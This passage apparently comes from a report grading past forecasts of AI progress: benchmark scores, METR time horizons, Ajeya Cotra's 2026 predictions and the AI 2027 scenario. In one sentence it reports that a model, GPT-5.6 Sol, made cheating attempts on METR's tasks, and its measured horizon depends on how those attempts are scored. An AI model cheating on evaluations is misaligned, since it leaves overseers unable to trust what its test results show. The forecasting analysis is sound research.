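|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
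| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first three rows show the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. Well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50%, because the result would be above their median as often as below it. Both groups were far below that. On the Olympiad question, which has a yes-or-no answer, the Brier scores are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the worst possible score of 1.

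The four failures are related, because better mathematical reasoning affects at least two of the questions and general progress in language models affects all four. Still, the experts did better than the superforecasters on every question, which is some evidence that knowing the field helped.

### Forecasts that came due in 2026

Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026 from a trend in Chatbot Arena ratings. Their high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, and the best published score in February was 80.9%. The forecast was 6 points too high, which is less than the typical error of 9.5 points in their backtest. When they wrote the paper, the best score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a public harness was 62.2%. A simple forecast of no change from that score would have been 19 points too low, so their method clearly beat this baseline.

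The paper warned that its forecasts might be too cautious. The high forecast instead slightly overestimated the score, though faulty tasks may explain this. If those tasks limit a model without leaked answers to about 84%, a forecaster could judge ability correctly and still predict too high a score. The faulty tasks also undermine the forecast that models would reach 90% around March 2026, because when they reach it depends partly on leaked answers and lucky guesses.

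The other forecasts are harder to settle. The low-elicitation forecast of 54% applies only to the paper's own simple harness, so testing it would require running the models of January 2026 in that harness. The Cybench forecasts were 55% and 66%, and scores compared with them need the same check of harness and attempts. The RE-Bench forecast was an average score of 0.73, but METR's time-horizon method converts RE-Bench results into passes and failures, so the time horizons can't be used to check that forecast.

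#### METR's upper bound

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast an upper bound rather than a likely value. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's time horizon and how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. It then extended the trend from about two months before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model privately. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay below 20 hours.

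OpenAI's models appear to have stayed under the bound. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of about 6 hours, half Lee's figure for Opus 4.6. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, had a horizon of 11.3 hours under the standard scoring rule. Leaving out its cheating attempts gives 71 hours, so this comparison depends on the rule. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed in April, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. This doesn't contradict METR's bound, which didn't cover Anthropic, but the bound would have been wrong if applied to the whole industry.

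A single outcome below a forecast's 97.5% upper bound is weak evidence that the bound was correct. This would happen 97.5% of the time with a correct bound and 80% of the time if the bound were really the 80th percentile, so the outcome favours the correct bound by only about 1.2 to 1.

METR also considered it unlikely that OpenAI's on-trend agents would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold within six months. Its later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests that this was right by a wide margin. But Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If METR's threshold had counted researchers' own estimates, Anthropic would have passed it in late 2026. A forecast about a "speed-up" has to specify whose speed it means and who will measure it.

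FRI's 2026 expert panel has made forecasts that can soon be checked, including forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 and of scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems. Checking the time-horizon forecast will require deciding which of METR's suites and curves to use. Reasonable methods put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon between about 50 and 95 minutes, so METR's choice of method could determine whether a narrow forecast interval contains the outcome.

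### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains her reasoning. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median higher because recent growth might be faster than that trend.

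Seven weeks later, Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered her forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

The working-week horizon that Faisal reports from METR's November update is roughly 40 hours. The table compares that with the forecasts and with two simple baselines, which extend Opus 4.5's original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes at the two doubling times METR had already published:

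| Source | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 18 hours |
| Cotra, January | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Doubling every four months | 48 hours |
| Cotra, March | over 100 hours |
| METR's November result, as reported | about 40 hours so far |

This result is provisional. Measured against the November figure, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess is too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The four-month trend is closest, but in January nobody knew which of the two trends to trust.

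The year-end figure will probably be higher. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours would grow to about 52 by then, counting from METR's November publication, or to about 85, counting from when OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. If Cotra's January forecast was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 52 hours would be at about its 91st percentile and 85 hours beyond its 98th, so her forecast could prove to be a mild miss or a bad one. Her range was meant to contain the outcome only 60% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss 40% of such ranges.

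Her March guess is harder to score because she gave no range. She may have had the pace right but used too high a starting point. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 by the end of December takes about three doublings, or one every 3.5 months, which is almost exactly the pace now reported. But METR's reanalysis later that March suggested that Opus 4.6's true horizon might be well under 12 hours. The same growth would lead to 69 hours from a starting point of 8 hours 20 minutes, and to 44 hours from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest estimate in the reanalysis.

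The change of suite makes any verdict less certain. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those in METR's old suite, and she doubted that METR could make enough new ones to measure such long horizons. METR did build a harder suite, but its added tasks are more open-ended, and models may do worse on them than on the kind she had in mind. It is also unclear from the forecast whether a horizon published in 2027 would count if the model was released in December. Such a delay is possible because, according to METR, measuring a model usually takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later.

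### AI 2027 as a forecast

The AI 2027 scenario is a single detailed story without probabilities for each event, so nobody can give it a Brier score or check its coverage. But readers can compare its pace with actual progress, as the AI Futures Project did in February 2026 for the scenario's 2025 predictions. It concluded that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, anything the scenario places two years after its start would take about three years.

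Naam judges the scenario much more harshly, calculating that it overestimates the length of task AI can do in real research by more than a hundred times. But he compares a forecast for METR-style tasks with workplace records, so most of that factor comes from the gap between benchmarks and real work. On METR's own scale, the overestimate is still clear but far smaller. The scenario had models finishing tasks of several months by now. Two months of work is about 330 hours, eight times the reported horizon of one working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, actual horizons are about eleven months behind the forecast, or more if "several months" means more than two.

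AI may be speeding up research earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. METR found that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) If both comparisons hold, research sped up earlier than in the scenario, and with models that could do only much shorter tasks. The scenario would then have some dates roughly right but the mechanism partly wrong, so its remaining dates would deserve less trust than the number of correct predictions suggests. But METR's estimate covers only one company and includes causes other than AI.

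### Whether the errors run one way

Forecasters have most consistently underestimated scores on exam-style benchmarks. Generalists did so in 2021 and 2022, and the experts in FRI's tournament did too, but by less. The same pattern has appeared more recently in cybersecurity, where AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy network, but two did.

Some insiders also seem to have underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, but they are so uncertain that Greenblatt's forecast may still turn out to be nearly right.

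Forecasts have most clearly overestimated AI's ability to do long tasks. The AI 2027 scenario did this, and anyone who used benchmark time horizons to predict performance on real research would have overestimated it by more. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents still failed at more than half of real research tasks of two to four hours. In Steinhardt's first round, progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which used altered images to test how reliably a model resists deliberate interference.

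Evaluators therefore shouldn't correct every AI forecast upwards just because people misjudged MATH. Doing so would have made the 87% forecast for SWE-bench less accurate. A correction is reasonable when the same kind of forecaster has repeatedly missed in the same direction on the same kind of question, as AISI has with its cyber forecasts. Even so, it is easy to correct too much. Cotra acknowledges in her title that she had underestimated progress, and the revised forecast she made in response currently looks further off than the one it replaced.

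### What limits the record

The forecasts described here cover only about two dozen resolved questions, many with shared causes. They can reveal large, repeated errors, but not whether a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time. More questions about the same few benchmarks would add little information, so it would be more useful to ask about costs, adoption, security incidents and laboratory results, which depend on different causes.

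Changes to benchmarks further reduce the number of past forecasts that can be checked. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on the original suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available or would have needed major changes to the harness. A forecaster who wants to check an old prediction on the new scale may therefore have no earlier figures to compare it with. Forecasters can partly prevent this by naming the benchmark version in advance and asking the testers to keep a working copy of it.

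The choice of harness can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. Suppose someone had predicted that a model would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness, which would make the forecast right, but 62.7% with another, which would make it wrong. A forecaster who chooses the harness after seeing the results can claim success whether they predicted a score above or below 90%.

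#### Who grades the forecast

Many forecasters grade their own predictions, often because nobody else will. The AI Futures Project and Cotra both published unfavourable verdicts on their own forecasts, which counts in their favour, but an outside judge would be better when the wording is ambiguous. An outside judge can't settle some predictions, because they depend on the author's own impression. For example, *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of predictions for 2026, includes one that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a film of more than ten minutes that the author would find hard to tell from a festival entry.

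Several organisations can grade forecasts together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a joint analysis with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey. The forecasters submitted their predictions in advance, so nobody could quietly drop a bad one. The choice of questions still limits what a good score shows. The survey helps track something like the AI 2027 view, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. A good score on it wouldn't show that someone can forecast a risk that works differently, such as novices using AI to make a pathogen.

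The public remembers forecasts even more selectively than forecasters grade their own. If a hundred people each guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right. Those three may become known for their foresight, while the other 97 have little reason to remind anyone of their guesses. A track record is convincing only if it includes every forecast the person made and its date.

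#### Forecasts of harm

Almost all the resolved forecasts concern what models can do in tests, and hardly any concern the real-world harm that safety policies are meant to prevent. Success at forecasting test results doesn't establish skill at forecasting harm, because harm also depends on what attackers want, how well defenders prepare and how companies use their models.

Waiting can't supply the missing track record for forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies 99%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

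Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. If a forecast of AI-driven attacks leads hospitals to fix their systems and the attacks then fail, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Forecasters can partly avoid this by giving two probabilities, one if defences stay as they are and one if organisations take stated precautions, but only one of those conditions will occur, so the other probability can't be checked.

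Forecasts of smaller harms would give quicker feedback. An evaluator could forecast how many confirmed computer break-ins in the next year will have an AI agent carrying out most of the attack, or how soon attackers will use AI to exploit a software flaw after it becomes public. Victims often don't know how an attacker got in, and some won't report the break-in, so the forecaster would have to name in advance whose count will decide whether the forecast was right.
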